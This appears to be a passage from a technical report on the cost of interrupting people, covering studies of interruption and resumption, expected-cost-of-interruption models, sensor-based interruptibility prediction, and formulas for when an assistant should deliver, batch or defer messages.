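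The email experiment shows that time and effort can move in opposite directions, but each batch lasted only about 20 minutes, so Mark and colleagues could not tell whether people would get used to the interruptions or the stress would build up over a day. A fact sheet also supplied the answers, so the work was routine and there was little room for its quality to fall.

Results on quality are mixed in other studies too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions made people's work worse as well as slower. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, an experiment that interrupted people as they gathered information for a choice, found no overall decline in the quality of their choices. Its results suggest that people remembered part of what they had learned before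 the interruption and combined it with what they learned afterwards.

### What people do after an alert

Laboratory experiments return people to their task automatically when an interruption ends, but at work people have to return on their own. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) used software to log 2,267 hours of computer activity by 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. The average user received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. If someone switched to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that the alert had caused the switch.

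| | Email | Instant messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by a switch within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| Average time before returning to any suspended application | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time before resuming the suspended work, after an immediate switch | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |

People spent some of this time on things other than the message that had arrived. While they were away, they opened emails about seven times as often as in the five minutes before the alert. As they returned to their work, they switched rapidly between windows. Iqbal and Horvitz counted the work as resumed only when someone had stayed in the suspended application for more than 15 seconds. In 27% of cases, people took more than two hours to return to the window they had been using. Interviews with 14 of them suggested that they did not realise how much time they spent away.

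The logs do not show that the alerts caused all of this. People who switched to email more than 15 seconds after an alert took 15 minutes 50 seconds to resume after coming back, almost as long as after an immediate switch. Iqbal and Horvitz interpret the delayed switches as a sign that people had chosen to go. Everyone interviewed also said they habitually checked email without an alert. Much of the time away may therefore follow from any visit to the inbox. An alert causes that time away only if the person would not have checked email soon anyway, and the study had no period without alerts for comparison.

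In the logs, people returned sooner to windows that were more than 75% visible than to windows less than 25% visible, which is consistent with the memory-for-goals model's account of cues. But this is a correlation, and people may leave a window in view because they intend to come back to it soon.

Some people also seem to use the interruption lag to finish what they are doing. They completed paragraphs at a rate of 12.8 a minute between an email alert and an immediate switch, compared with 0.8 a minute before the alert. But the lag averaged only two seconds, so by a rough calculation they finished a paragraph in fewer than half of these switches. A system that let its question wait quietly for half a minute would give people a better chance to reach a stopping place.

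### Where "23 minutes" comes from

Gloria Mark's 23-minute figure does not measure how long people need to recover from an interruption, though articles on productivity often cite it that way. UC Irvine, where Mark is a professor of informatics, did so in its summary of a *Forbes* article, reporting that "it takes over 23 minutes to fully regain focus".

Mark gave the exact number, 23 minutes 15 seconds, in an interview with Gallup and in the slides of her 2008 talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking*. Her team had followed 36 office workers for about three days each, timing every activity to the second. They then grouped activities that shared a purpose, people and timetable into "working spheres", which are roughly projects. When people returned to an interrupted project the same day, they did so after an average of about 23 minutes, having worked on an average of 1.92 other projects in between.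 The 23-minute average leaves out the 18% of interrupted work that people did not resume that day, and anything interrupted in the last hour.

*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports on 24 employees of a company that provided technology and accounting services to bond managers. On average, they returned to interrupted work after 25 minutes 26 seconds, having worked in 2.26 other spheres of work in the meantime. Mark cited the 25-minute figure in a later podcast interview with Cara Capuano of UC Irvine, adding that "there's a lot that happens in between".

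The 23-minute version probably comes from a larger set of observations. For *Managing Currents of Work*, González and Mark (2005) added 12 people from a medical consulting firm to the same 24. Their other averages, such as 12.2 working spheres a day, match the ones in the slides. The paper on the email experiment, which writers often cite for the 23 minutes, does not contain the number.

Other work can account for almost the whole interval. The 24 employees spent an average of 11 minutes 4 seconds in a working sphere before moving on, and 2.26 stretches of that length add up to about 25 minutes. This is a rough check because the stretches varied greatly in length, but it leaves very little time for 23 minutes of struggling to concentrate. The interval's standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few long absences must have pulled the average up.

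*The many faces of information technology interruptions* (Addas and Pinsonneault, 2015) repeats earlier estimates that office workers face more than 70 suspensions a day and take 1 to 24 minutes to resume after each one. At 24 minutes each, 70 suspensions would take 28 hours, so the top of the range makes sense only as elapsed time that includes other work and perhaps other interruptions. The measurements whose methods are clear differ mainly in what they count.

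| Result | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3–1.8 seconds | The secondary task ends | The person makes the first click in the old task |
| 8–10 minutes | The person switches to email or messages | The person opens any suspended application |
| 11–17 minutes | The person opens a suspended application | The person stays in the suspended work for more than 15 seconds |
| 23–25 minutes | The person leaves a project unfinished | The person returns to that project the same day |

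People usually return to interrupted work. In the 2005 office study, they resumed 77% of it the same day, and in nine of ten of those cases nobody had visibly prompted them. In the 1920s, the psychologist Maria Ovsiankina studied this tendency, now called the Ovsiankina effect. Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones, which became known as the Zeigarnik effect. A 2025 meta-analysis by Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier supported the tendency to resume but found no memory advantage for unfinished tasks. A designer can therefore expect the office worker to return to her report but shouldn't assume that she will remember where she was. One employee in the 2005 study said that he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested it again.

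### Interruptions that help

Some interruptions improve work. Addas and Pinsonneault distinguish intrusions, which are unrelated to what a person is doing, from interventions, which point out a gap between the person's performance and what the task requires. They cite a 1993 study of 72 people in mock recruitment sessions, in which computer feedback helped people return their attention to the task.

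Employees in the office study made a similar distinction. One manager called a question about his current project an "interaction" and a question about anything else a "disruption". The email experiment supports this only in part, because people were equally slow, and reported about the same stress, whether the supervisor asked about personnel or hot dogs. The personnel questions were on the same topic as the emails but did not help anyone answer them. A relevant interruption probably saves time only when it contains something the person can use.

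Interruptions can also help by changing a person's state of mind. Monk and colleagues cite experiments in which interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks but harmed them on complex ones. One common explanation is that competition for attention raises arousal, which helps with easy work. Altmann and colleagues add that a break can restore attention that has faded during a long, monotonous task.

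Whether a query is an intrusion depends on what the person is doing when it arrives. The Helsinki question is essential to the assistant's task, but it intrudes on the office worker because it has nothing to do with the report. If she were planning the call at that moment, she might welcome the question. Similarly, a programmer reading the code that an agent is changing might benefit from a question about it, while a colleague concentrating on another project would not.

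### What a designer can put a price on

The most measurable part of the cost is the time a person spends answering and getting back to work, followed by the added risk of a mistake. A designer could write them as

c = v × (a + r) + Δp × w

where v is the value of the person's time, a is the time needed to answer, r is the extra time needed to resume, Δp is the increase in the chance of an error, and w is the cost of that error.

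Suppose the office worker's time is worth $1 a minute, and a question takes her 5 seconds to answer and 1 second to recover from. Those 6 seconds cost 10 cents. If the question also raises the chance of a slip by 4 percentage points, as in the UNRAVEL experiment, and a slip takes 5 minutes to correct, the expected cost of errors is 20 cents. The increase in slips is probably smaller for someone who can reread her last sentence. For a pilot halfway through a checklist, the cost of a slip, w, is so large that the time hardly matters. All these values change from moment to moment, and an interruption tends to cost less at a breakpoint, a boundary between two parts of a task.

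The minutes before someone returns to a project are harder to include. People spend most of those minutes on other work, which also has value, so adding 23 minutes to r would overstate the loss. The designer should instead count only the harm from the delay that the query adds, which may be zero for a report due next week and large for one due in half an hour. Estimating that delay would require comparing people who received a query with similar people who did not, and neither the Microsoft logs nor the office observations provide that comparison.

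Stress is the hardest effect to include in the formula. In the email experiment, it rose by about 2.5 points on a 20-point scale, but the results don't show how many minutes or dollars a point is worth. Asking people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption avoids this problem because they make the conversion themselves.

A designer also cannot assume that every interruption is equally disruptive. Monk found in a 2004 experiment that people resumed faster when interruptions came more often, perhaps because they kept rehearsing the suspended task. A formula based on time alone could therefore score the tenth question in an hour as less disruptive than the first, even though the person may be under much more strain by then. Mark and colleagues recommend that software track interruptions over a long period to avoid overloading people. An interruption budget, which caps the number of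 discretionary queries an agent may make in a task, is a crude way to do this without quantifying stress.

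## Estimating how interruptible a person is now

A question that reaches the office worker while she is deleting old emails costs her less than one that arrives in the middle of an argument. The assistant can't observe her concentration directly, but it can estimate the odds from her typing, her open windows and her calendar. The expected cost of interruption (ECI) turns those odds into a single figure. It is the cost of interrupting her in each state of attention, weighted by the probability of that state given the evidence:

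ECI = Σ p(state | evidence) × cost of this interruption in that state

### Putting a price on each state

Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), describe how the Notification Platform, a Microsoft Research system for routing alerts, used this formula. The platform distinguished about fifteen states of attention, including high-focus solo work, conversation in the office, driving and sleeping. For each state and each kind of interruption, users said how many dollars they would pay to avoid the interruption. Medical decision analysts already asked such willingness-to-pay questions, and Horvitz and Apacible found that users were comfortable answering them.

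Suppose the office worker would pay $3 to avoid the assistant's question when she is concentrating hard and $0.50 when she is doing light work. If the assistant estimates a 0.6 chance that she is concentrating hard and a 0.4 chance that she is doing light work, the expected cost of interruption (ECI) is 0.6 × $3 + 0.4 × $0.50 = $2.00. The assistant should ask only if the answer is worth more than $2.00.

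The cost of an interruption depends on how the message is delivered. In a sample run of the Notification Platform, phone calls had the highest expected cost, followed by pager messages and then on-screen alerts. A small alert with a chime had a higher expected cost than a full-sized silent one, so muting an alert reduced the cost for that user more than shrinking it did.

Wrong prices can distort the ECI as much as wrong probabilities can. If the office worker would really pay $6 to protect her concentration, the ECI is $3.80. With the old prices, the ECI would be below $3.80 even if the assistant were certain she was concentrating.

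People don't have to pay the amounts they name, and they may misjudge them. Interviews in the Microsoft logging study suggested that people did not realise how long they stayed away from their work after an alert, which could lead them to name amounts that are too low. The amounts also depend on how much money a person has, so they are more reliable for comparing interruptions to one person than for choosing which of two colleagues to interrupt.

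### Learning from recorded work

Horvitz and Apacible built a tool, the Interruption Workbench, to learn these probabilities from a person's own work. It logged activity on the computer while a video camera filmed over the person's shoulder. The person later watched the video and marked where the cost of an interruption changed between low, medium and high. They could then give each level a dollar value for each kind of interruption.

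The tool cut the recording into two-second cases. Each case paired the person's label with what the software had sensed, such as the active application, typing, switches between programs, meetings, nearby conversation and whether the person was facing the screen. A learning program then searched for a Bayesian network that fitted the cases. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. This network predicted the cost level directly, without using the fifteen states.

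Two people each supplied about five hours of recordings. The table gives the share of cases in which each method picked the right level.

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the person's most common level | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| The person's own model, all signals | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| The person's own model, computer activity only | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The other person's model | 0.32 | 0.28 |
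| A model trained on both people and a third | 0.55 | 0.66 |

When the researchers swapped the models between the two people, accuracy fell slightly below random guessing among three levels. Pooling the data restored accuracy for Person 2, but accuracy for Person 1 was still barely above the baseline. The pooled data included recordings of the people the model was tested on, so these results don't show how well a pooled model would work for someone new.

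Even the personal models would probably be less accurate on a new day. Horvitz and Apacible drew their test cases at random from the same hours as the training cases. Person 1's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 cases, or about once every minute and a half, so most test cases had very similar neighbours in the training data.

### Sensors and human judges

People often glance through an office door to decide whether to go in, so their ability to judge interruptibility is a natural standard for a model. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), recorded 602 hours in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer asked each administrator to rate their interruptibility from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "highly non-interruptible". Forty other people, none of whom recognised the administrators, then watched the 15 or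 30 seconds of video just before a rating and guessed what it was.

On the five-point scale, these judges were right 30.7% of the time, about as often as if they had always answered 5. When scored only on whether they had separated 5 from the other ratings, they were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 70.6% for always guessing "not 5". When the judges were wrong, they usually thought the administrators were more available than the administrators had reported. Confident judges were no more accurate than the rest.

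A statistical model made the same two-way distinction with 82.4% accuracy, against a baseline of 68.0% on the full set of ratings. Its sensor data were simulated by research assistants, who watched the recordings and noted what a sensor could have detected, such as the administrator talking on the phone or a visitor sitting down. Using only whether anyone in the room was talking gave 75.9% accuracy. The comparison with the judges favours the model, because it was trained on other ratings by the same four people, whom the judges did not know.

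Fogarty, Hudson and Lai then tested real sensors in the offices of ten employees at a corporate research laboratory. They installed microphones, motion detectors, and switches on doors and phones, and logged computer activity. The paper on this second study, *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), was published before the paper on the first.

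| Employees | Model accuracy | Always guessing "not 5" |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 79.5% | 70.1% |
| Two managers | 87.7% | 70.3% |
| Five researchers | 81.1% | 68.0% |
| Three interns in shared offices | 80.1% | 73.6% |

The phone was the best single signal for managers. For researchers, who did more programming, the best signal was talking, followed by mouse activity in a programming tool.

The overall accuracy doesn't show that the model missed ratings of 5 much more often than it wrongly predicted them. Employees gave a 5 on 292 occasions, and the model for all ten employees identified only 135 of them (46%). It wrongly predicted a 5 on 43 of the other 683 occasions. A system that relied on this model would rarely withhold an interruption unnecessarily, but it would still interrupt at more than half of the worst moments.

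### Labels that interrupt

A personal model needs labels from the person, and collecting them is itself an interruption. One of the ten employees found the prompts so annoying that she asked the researchers to remove the sensors.

*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the video sessions with an occasional pop-up that played a harp sound and had the user click "Busy" or "Not Busy". Users chose how many times an hour it could appear and could pause it for an hour or a day. If someone was using the computer or talking and did not answer, BusyBody recorded them as busy. This was a reasonable guess, but it meant that some of the model's training labels were assumptions instead of users' answers.

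Once trained, BusyBody needed only the dollar cost of an interruption when the person was busy and when they were free. One participant set these at $1 and $0, so the ECI in dollars equaled the probability that the participant was busy. After several weeks, the models for four participants were between 70% and 87% accurate. The paper gives no baseline for comparison. Always guessing "busy" would be 80% accurate for someone who was busy 80% of the time, so some of the models may have been no better than a constant guess.

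The participants called the prompts "somewhat annoying". The most accurate model was trained on 2,365 cases from one person. At five seconds per answer, labelling them would have taken that person more than three hours, not counting the resumption lag after each prompt. Starting with a model trained on colleagues' data can reduce this burden. In the study of ten employees, data from the managers improved early predictions for the researchers, and the benefit faded as the researchers supplied more of their own data.

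A system can also ask only when the label would change what it does. Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesphone*, applied this idea to a mobile phone that decided whether to ring or send a caller to voicemail. It used the calendar to estimate the cost of a call, but people don't attend every meeting in their calendars. The formula therefore has two parts:

ECI = p(attends) × expected cost during the meeting + (1 − p(attends)) × usual cost at that hour

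Suppose a call would cost the office worker $4 in a meeting and $0.50 otherwise, and there is an even chance that she will attend, so the expected cost of interruption (ECI) is $2.25. If putting the call off would cost her $1, the phone should send it to voicemail. If the phone asks beforehand and she says she is skipping the meeting, it can let the call ring, which costs her $0.50 instead of $1. Because that happens half the time, asking saves an average of $0.25 per call. If the question costs $0.50, the phone should ask only when the expected number of such calls is more than two.

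The models correctly predicted the cost level for 81% of the 100 appointments held back for testing, and attendance for 92%. Only two members of the research team had used the phone, for four months, and they had not formally evaluated how well it handled calls.

### What people say and what they do

*Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (Fogarty, Ko and colleagues, 2005) measured how people behaved when interrupted, rather than asking them to rate or put a price on interruptions. In a laboratory, 20 programmers worked on a small drawing program. About every three minutes, an icon flashed to announce a two-digit multiplication problem, which they could open when they liked.

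The 475 delays fell into three groups, averaging 2.3, 6.9 and 43 seconds. A model based on editor activity separated the shortest group from the other two with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for assuming that programmers were always interruptible. Several edits in the previous 15 seconds were the best sign that a programmer would put off the problem.

The designer still had to choose between missing more interruptible moments and interrupting more often at bad times. At one threshold, the model correctly identified 75% of interruptible moments and 68% of uninterruptible ones. At a lower threshold, it correctly identified 90% of interruptible moments but only 46% of uninterruptible ones, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

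A long delay does not mean that the interruption did much harm. The screen recordings showed programmers finishing an edit or reaching the line they were looking for before they opened the problem. Some who had just pasted in a block of code spent more than a minute adapting it first. The interruptions led to very few programming errors, probably because the programmers could wait. The delay therefore suggests how disruptive an immediate interruption would have been, and a system that took over the screen without warning might have done more harm. The study collected no ratings or prices from programmers, so it cannot show how many dollars a 43-second delay represents.

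### Signals in recent systems

Coding assistants now collect data on developers' activity in the editor, and they usually count accepted suggestions instead of asking developers about interruptions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) tests a filter that decides whether to generate a suggestion. Its inputs include typing speed, pauses, undo commands, error counts and how many recent suggestions the developer accepted.

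In offline tests, the filter had an ROC-AUC of 0.726, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one about 73% of the time. Its probability estimates were weaker. Their Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.139, only slightly better than the score of about 0.150 from predicting the overall acceptance rate of 18.4% every time. This matters because the ECI formula uses the probability itself, not just the ranking.

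At the research centre where Al Awad and colleagues deployed the filter, acceptance rose from 18.4% of suggestions to 34.2%. Only nine developers used the assistant regularly, and the study compared two periods without random assignment. The filter can explain only part of the rise. If it had worked as it did in the offline tests, acceptance would have reached about 27%. Even with every blocked request counted as a refusal, developers accepted 486 suggestions out of 2,190 requests, or 22%, which is still above the original 18.4%. Blocking bad suggestions doesn't improve the remaining ones, so something else probably changed, such as the developers' familiarity with the tool.

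Acceptance also doesn't distinguish bad timing from wrong code, since a developer may reject a suggestion for either reason. A designer needs to separate the two, but the filter's strongest predictor was the developer's recent acceptance record, which could reflect either.

The same researchers tested timing more directly in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025). When suggestions appeared after every keystroke, developers accepted 4.9% of them. Waiting for a fixed pause, set between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds depending on the day, raised this to 15.4%. An adaptive delay, based on recent acceptances and an estimate of whether the developer was writing or debugging, raised it to 18.6%. The fixed pause achieved about three quarters of the total gain, although the phases ran one after another and again involved only nine regular users. Developers had first labelled their own work with up to seven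 states, but they found this tedious and their labels were too inconsistent to use.

Smart glasses can sense more of a person's surroundings. *Pro²Assist* (2026) uses head movement and video from the wearer's viewpoint to follow the steps of a task. But perception errors can cause interruptions. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes an assistant called Satori that missed hand movements, lost track of the current step and repeatedly asked for confirmation.

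Choosing the moment is still hard even for a capable language model. In *MemoProAgent* (2026), a test of reminders based on first-person video, GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded 96% of the time when the researchers supplied both the relevant memory and the right moment, but 38% of the time when it had to choose the moment itself. The test used recorded video and measured only whether a reminder was due, so success in daily life could be lower if the wearer is also busy.

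Physiological sensors come closer to measuring effort. *Signals of Success and Struggle* (2026) notes that pupil size reflects both thinking and emotion and that eye movements reveal how people control their attention, but that researchers rarely combine these signals with heart measurements. There is little evidence from ordinary work. Schaule, Johanssen and colleagues inferred mental load from a smartwatch in *Employing Consumer Wearables to Detect Office Workers' Cognitive Load for Interruption Management* (2018), but they studied only three office workers, too few to show whether the method would work for other people. *Modeling Opportune Moments for Transitions and Breaks at Work* (2020) notes that people find it hard to keep several wearable sensors on and that the sensors sometimes fail. Its four-week study of 25 people used computer logs and facial expressions instead.

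### What the sensors reveal

A camera that estimates interruptibility from someone's face also records their mood, and a microphone that listens for talking could record what they say. When Fogarty, Hudson and Lai left out the microphone, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 81.6% for managers and from 81.1% to 78.9% for researchers, and did not change for interns. For people who work mostly at a screen, the extra accuracy may not justify a microphone in the room.

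Computer activity can be revealing too. BusyBody logged window titles, file names and web addresses. Al Awad and colleagues say that their filter never inspects code, but it uses a complexity score that software calculates by parsing the code, though it keeps only the score. Their classifier for writing and debugging sends recent code changes to a language model. An employer could use any of these logs to monitor staff, so keeping the data on the person's own computer, as BusyBody could, is a sensible default.

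### When a status setting is enough

A "do not disturb" setting needs no sensors. The office models learned to predict what people would say about their own interruptibility. People say this directly when they set a status, so a recently set status should be more accurate than a model's prediction. It becomes unreliable when people forget to change it. Fogarty, Ko and colleagues cite a telephone system whose users left the flag on so often that callers began to ignore it. To match the model for the ten employees, a status would have to be right about four times in five.

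An end time removes much of the need to remember. In *FocusBuddy* (2026), a virtual pet reminded 20 students to look after themselves at their desks, and nearly all of them asked for controls such as quiet hours, a snooze button and a grace period after a break. A system can also update the status automatically. *The Cost of Interruptions at Work* describes FlowLight, which estimates availability from a person's current and past computer activity. It then changes the colour of a desk light and mutes Skype when the person seems busy.

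Interrupting the office worker costs $3 or $0.50, depending on what she is doing. The system should therefore always ask a question worth $5 and never ask one worth 20 cents, and it needs to estimate her state only for questions worth between $0.50 and $3. If few questions fall in that range, or if she spends whole afternoons writing and can say when she will finish, a status setting should do about as well as a model. A model is more useful when her attention changes every few minutes and many questions fall in that range. It can then also forecast when she will next be free, which helps with bounded deferral, where the system holds a message until she is free or a maximum wait has passed.

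## Calculating whether to deliver a message now, later or in a batch

To decide when to deliver a message, the assistant has to estimate both how much an interruption would disrupt the office worker and what she would lose by seeing the message later. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) gives formulas for comparing the two in the Priorities email system.

### What a message loses by waiting

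A message's criticality can be defined as the difference between the value of the best action available now and the value of the best action still available later. An email about a competitive bid can lose most of its value within minutes. A note about a meeting loses value until the meeting and much more slowly afterward, because few options remain.

Working this out separately for every email would be impractical. The model instead sorts messages into classes, each of which loses value at a constant rate, and a classifier estimates the probability that a message belongs to each class:

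expected criticality = Σ p(class | message) × loss per minute in that class

Suppose the Helsinki colleague emails the office worker while she is writing. The email has a 0.1 chance of being urgent, in which case she loses $0.50 for every minute she doesn't see it. It has a 0.9 chance of being routine, in which case she loses $0.01 a minute. On average, she loses 0.1 × $0.50 + 0.9 × $0.01 = $0.059 for every minute she doesn't see the email.

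An alert saves only the time until she would have looked anyway, so the model also estimates when she will next check her email without prompting:

value of alerting now = expected criticality × expected time until she looks

net value = value of alerting now − expected cost of interruption

If she would look in 30 minutes anyway, an alert is worth 30 minutes × $0.059 per minute = $1.77. Interrupting her costs $2.00, as in the earlier example, so the net value is −$0.23 and the system should not alert her. A 0.12 chance of urgency or a 35-minute wait would be enough to raise the alert's value just above $2.00.

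The expected wait must account for the time since her last check. Suppose she is equally likely to check her email 20 or 60 minutes after the previous check, and the message arrives at 30 minutes. She did not check at 20 minutes, so she will check at 60, 30 minutes after the message arrives. A system that used the average interval of 40 minutes would calculate a wait of 10 minutes and value the alert at only $0.59.

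Each passing minute also reduces what an alert can save by $0.059. An alert that isn't worth sending when the email arrives therefore becomes worth sending later only if something changes, such as her becoming easier to interrupt or another message arriving.

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel trained their classifier on about 1,500 emails, split roughly evenly between high and low priority. The classifier could use single words, phrases such as "as soon as possible", references to future dates, the number of recipients and the sender's position in the organisation. One of the three researchers then rated the urgency of 200 emails from 1 to 100, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the system's estimates.

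That is good evidence that Priorities could rank one person's email, but weaker evidence that it could decide when to interrupt, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimated loss were twice the true one. The alert in the example would then appear to be worth $3.54, and the system would send it.

Many Microsoft employees tried a version of Priorities that sorted email by criticality. It could also play a different sound for urgent messages, open them on the screen, or forward them to a pager when the user was away. A more advanced prototype, Priorities-Attend, used the net-value formula, but the team was still developing ways to assess interruption costs for it. The paper does not compare either version with ordinary alerts.

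### Putting several messages in one alert

Suppose two emails like the first are waiting. An alert that covers both costs $2.40 instead of $2.00 because it takes longer to read, but the office worker stops writing only once. Together the emails are worth 2 × $1.77 = $3.54, so the alert has a net value of $1.14. The system should therefore send it, although neither email justified an alert alone.

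The model adds the two values as if the emails were independent. Horvitz and colleagues warn that this can overestimate the value of a combined alert, because emails that arrive in sequence are often about the same thing. If the second email only repeats the first, the pair is still worth $1.77 and the alert costs more than it saves. The second email has to add at least $0.63 to justify the combined alert.

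The system must also decide how long to keep collecting messages. A similar problem arises in computer networks, where a machine has to acknowledge the data packets it receives but can acknowledge many at once. *Online TCP Acknowledgment under General Delays* (Bhore, Pawłowski and Umboh, 2026) describes the standard rule, which Dooly, Goldman and Scott published in 1998. The receiver waits until the total cost of delay since the last acknowledgement equals the cost of sending one, then acknowledges all the waiting packets.

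If an alert costs $2.00 and each email loses $0.059 a minute, the system would hold a single email for about 34 minutes. If a new email arrived every 10 minutes, the system would send the first three together after about 21 minutes.

This rule never costs more than twice as much as the best schedule possible with all arrival times known in advance. For each batch, the rule costs $2.00 in delay and $2.00 for the alert. During the same period, the best schedule must either include an alert, which costs $2.00, or leave the same messages waiting, which also costs $2.00.

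The guarantee can fail when the delay costs of separate messages don't add up. Suppose ten updates about one late delivery arrive 41 minutes apart. Being out of date costs the office worker 5 cents a minute, up to $2.00, however many updates she has missed. The rule would send each update separately after 40 minutes, at a total cost of $40. Holding all ten until the last one arrived would cost $4, half for the delay and half for a single alert.

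Bhore and colleagues prove that in such cases the rule can do worse as the number of messages grows, which corrects a claim in the original work. They offer a replacement, but even the best rule that doesn't use randomness has a worst case that grows with the logarithm of the number of messages. A system that batches related messages therefore needs to recognise that they are related, both to judge the value of an alert and to decide when to send it.

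A system that delivers messages at fixed times doesn't need these estimates. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* describes a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 237 people to receive phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who received batches three times a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who received them as usual.

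But a timetable treats every message alike. If deliveries were four hours apart, a message would wait two hours on average. That would cost $1.20 for the routine email in the example and $60 for the urgent one, so a timetable needs a way to let urgent messages through.

### Waiting until the person is free

Someone who is busy now may be free in a minute, when an alert would do little harm. The net-value formula and the batching rule don't take this into account. Bounded deferral does, by holding the alert until the person is free or a maximum time has passed. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out what the maximum should be.

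They assume that a person is either busy or free, and that an interruption costs c if the person is busy and nothing if the person is free. If interrupting a free person also costs something, c can stand for the difference between the two costs. For the office worker, whose interruptions cost $3 when she was busy and $0.50 when she was free, c would be $2.50.

Let f(t) be the value the message has lost by time t after its arrival, and g(t) the probability that she is still busy then. If the system sets the maximum wait at t, the expected total cost is:

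W(t) = (c + f(t)) × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × (−g′(s)) ds

The first term covers the case in which she is still busy when time runs out, so she is interrupted and also suffers the full delay. The integral covers the cases in which she becomes free at some earlier time s, and the only loss is the drop in the message's value by then. −g′(s) is the probability density of her becoming free at time s.

Differentiating W(t) shows what happens if the system extends the limit slightly:

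W′(t) = f′(t) × g(t) + c × g′(t)

If she is still busy, the extra delay adds a penalty of f′(t). If she becomes free during that time, the system avoids the interruption cost c. The second term reduces the total because g′(t) is negative.

The simplest assumption is that a busy person becomes free at a constant rate λ. She is then just as likely to become free in the next second however long she has already been busy, so g(t) = e^(−λt) and:

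W′(t) = e^(−λt) × (f′(t) − λc)

This equals zero when f′(t) = λc. Extending the limit reduces the expected cost while the message is losing value more slowly than λc, and increases it once the message is losing value faster.

Achlioptas and Horvitz used logs from 113 Microsoft employees, mostly program managers, developers and testers, to see how long people stay busy. The employees had written their own rules for what counted as busy, based on the active program and whether anyone was talking nearby. The logs covered 10 am to 4 pm on three working days and contained 4,803 busy spells, averaging 43 seconds each.

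If λ is 1/43 per second and an interruption costs $1, then λc is about 2.3 cents a second. If a message loses value at a steady rate below this, the system should wait until the person is free, however long that takes. If the rate is higher, the system should interrupt at once. For example, a message that loses 1 cent a second costs 43 cents on average if the system waits, compared with $1 if it interrupts.

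Under these assumptions, even an email that is certain to be urgent should wait. Delay loses $0.50 a minute, so an average wait of 43 seconds costs about 36 cents. The 1999 model leaves out this short wait. It compares an alert now only with an unprompted check 30 minutes later, so the alert would be worth $15 and the system would interrupt immediately.

### How far to trust the 43 seconds

A message that arrives at random is more likely to fall in a long busy spell than in a short one, so the average wait can be longer than the average spell. If the spells have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average remaining wait is (μ² + σ²) / 2μ. With a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 52, that is about 53 seconds. If an immediate interruption costs $1, waiting until the person is free costs less only if the message loses less than about 1.9 cents of value a second.

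*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani), which analyzes the same logs, describes the length of a busy spell as an upper limit on how long a message has to wait. This is true for any single message, but the average wait can be longer than the average spell.

The definition of "busy" is a more serious problem. A rule based on the active program might classify the office worker as free whenever she left her report to look up a figure. She could still be holding a half-finished argument in her head, and an alert might make her lose it. Some of these short spells may therefore reflect changes of window rather than changes in concentration.

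Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani also compared the times when two Microsoft employees received email during a working week with their busy and free periods. Alerting them to every email on arrival would have interrupted one of them 20 times while busy and the other 80 times. Holding each alert for up to four minutes would have reduced these numbers to 4 and 0 respectively. The researchers calculated these figures from logs and neither employee received the delayed alerts, so the study can't show whether those alerts would have been less disruptive.

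The team then added bounded deferral to Priorities. Users set a maximum delay for each of three levels of urgency, with no equation to solve, and the system used recent logs to forecast how many interruptions an hour to expect. This is probably easier for most people than putting a number on the harm from each second of delay.

### Deadlines and messages that cannot wait

When a message loses value steadily and the person becomes free at a constant rate, a finite waiting limit is never the best choice. A limit can be useful when the message has a deadline. Suppose the office worker will lose $20 unless she learns within two minutes that her call has moved forward. Waiting costs nothing before the deadline, and an alert after it would be useless.

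If busy people become free at the rate in the Microsoft logs, she has about a 6% chance of still being busy after two minutes. Waiting until just before the deadline, then interrupting her if she is still busy, costs 0.06 × $1, or about 6 cents on average. Waiting without a limit carries the same chance of losing the whole $20, which costs $1.24 on average. In practice, the limit should leave her enough time to read the alert and join the call.

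Achlioptas and Horvitz model deadlines with an S-shaped cost curve, in which the message loses value slowly at first, quickly around the deadline and slowly again afterwards. The rate of loss f′(t) therefore rises above λc and later falls below it. The best finite limit on waiting is the time when f′(t) first rises above λc, because waiting beyond it costs more than it is expected to save. The system then has to compare this limit with waiting until the person is free.

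Their short algorithm makes only that comparison. If f′(t) = λc has fewer than two solutions, the system waits until the person is free. This can be the wrong choice for a message that loses value fastest at the start. Suppose an offer loses 5 cents of value a second for one minute and nothing after that. Waiting until the person is free would cost $1.62 on average, and delivering it at once would cost $1.

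| Message | Deliver now | Best finite limit | Wait until free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 cent a second | $1.00 | None | $0.43 |
| Loses $20 after two minutes | $1.00 | $0.06, at two minutes | $1.24 |
| Loses 5 cents a second for one minute | $1.00 | None | $1.62 |

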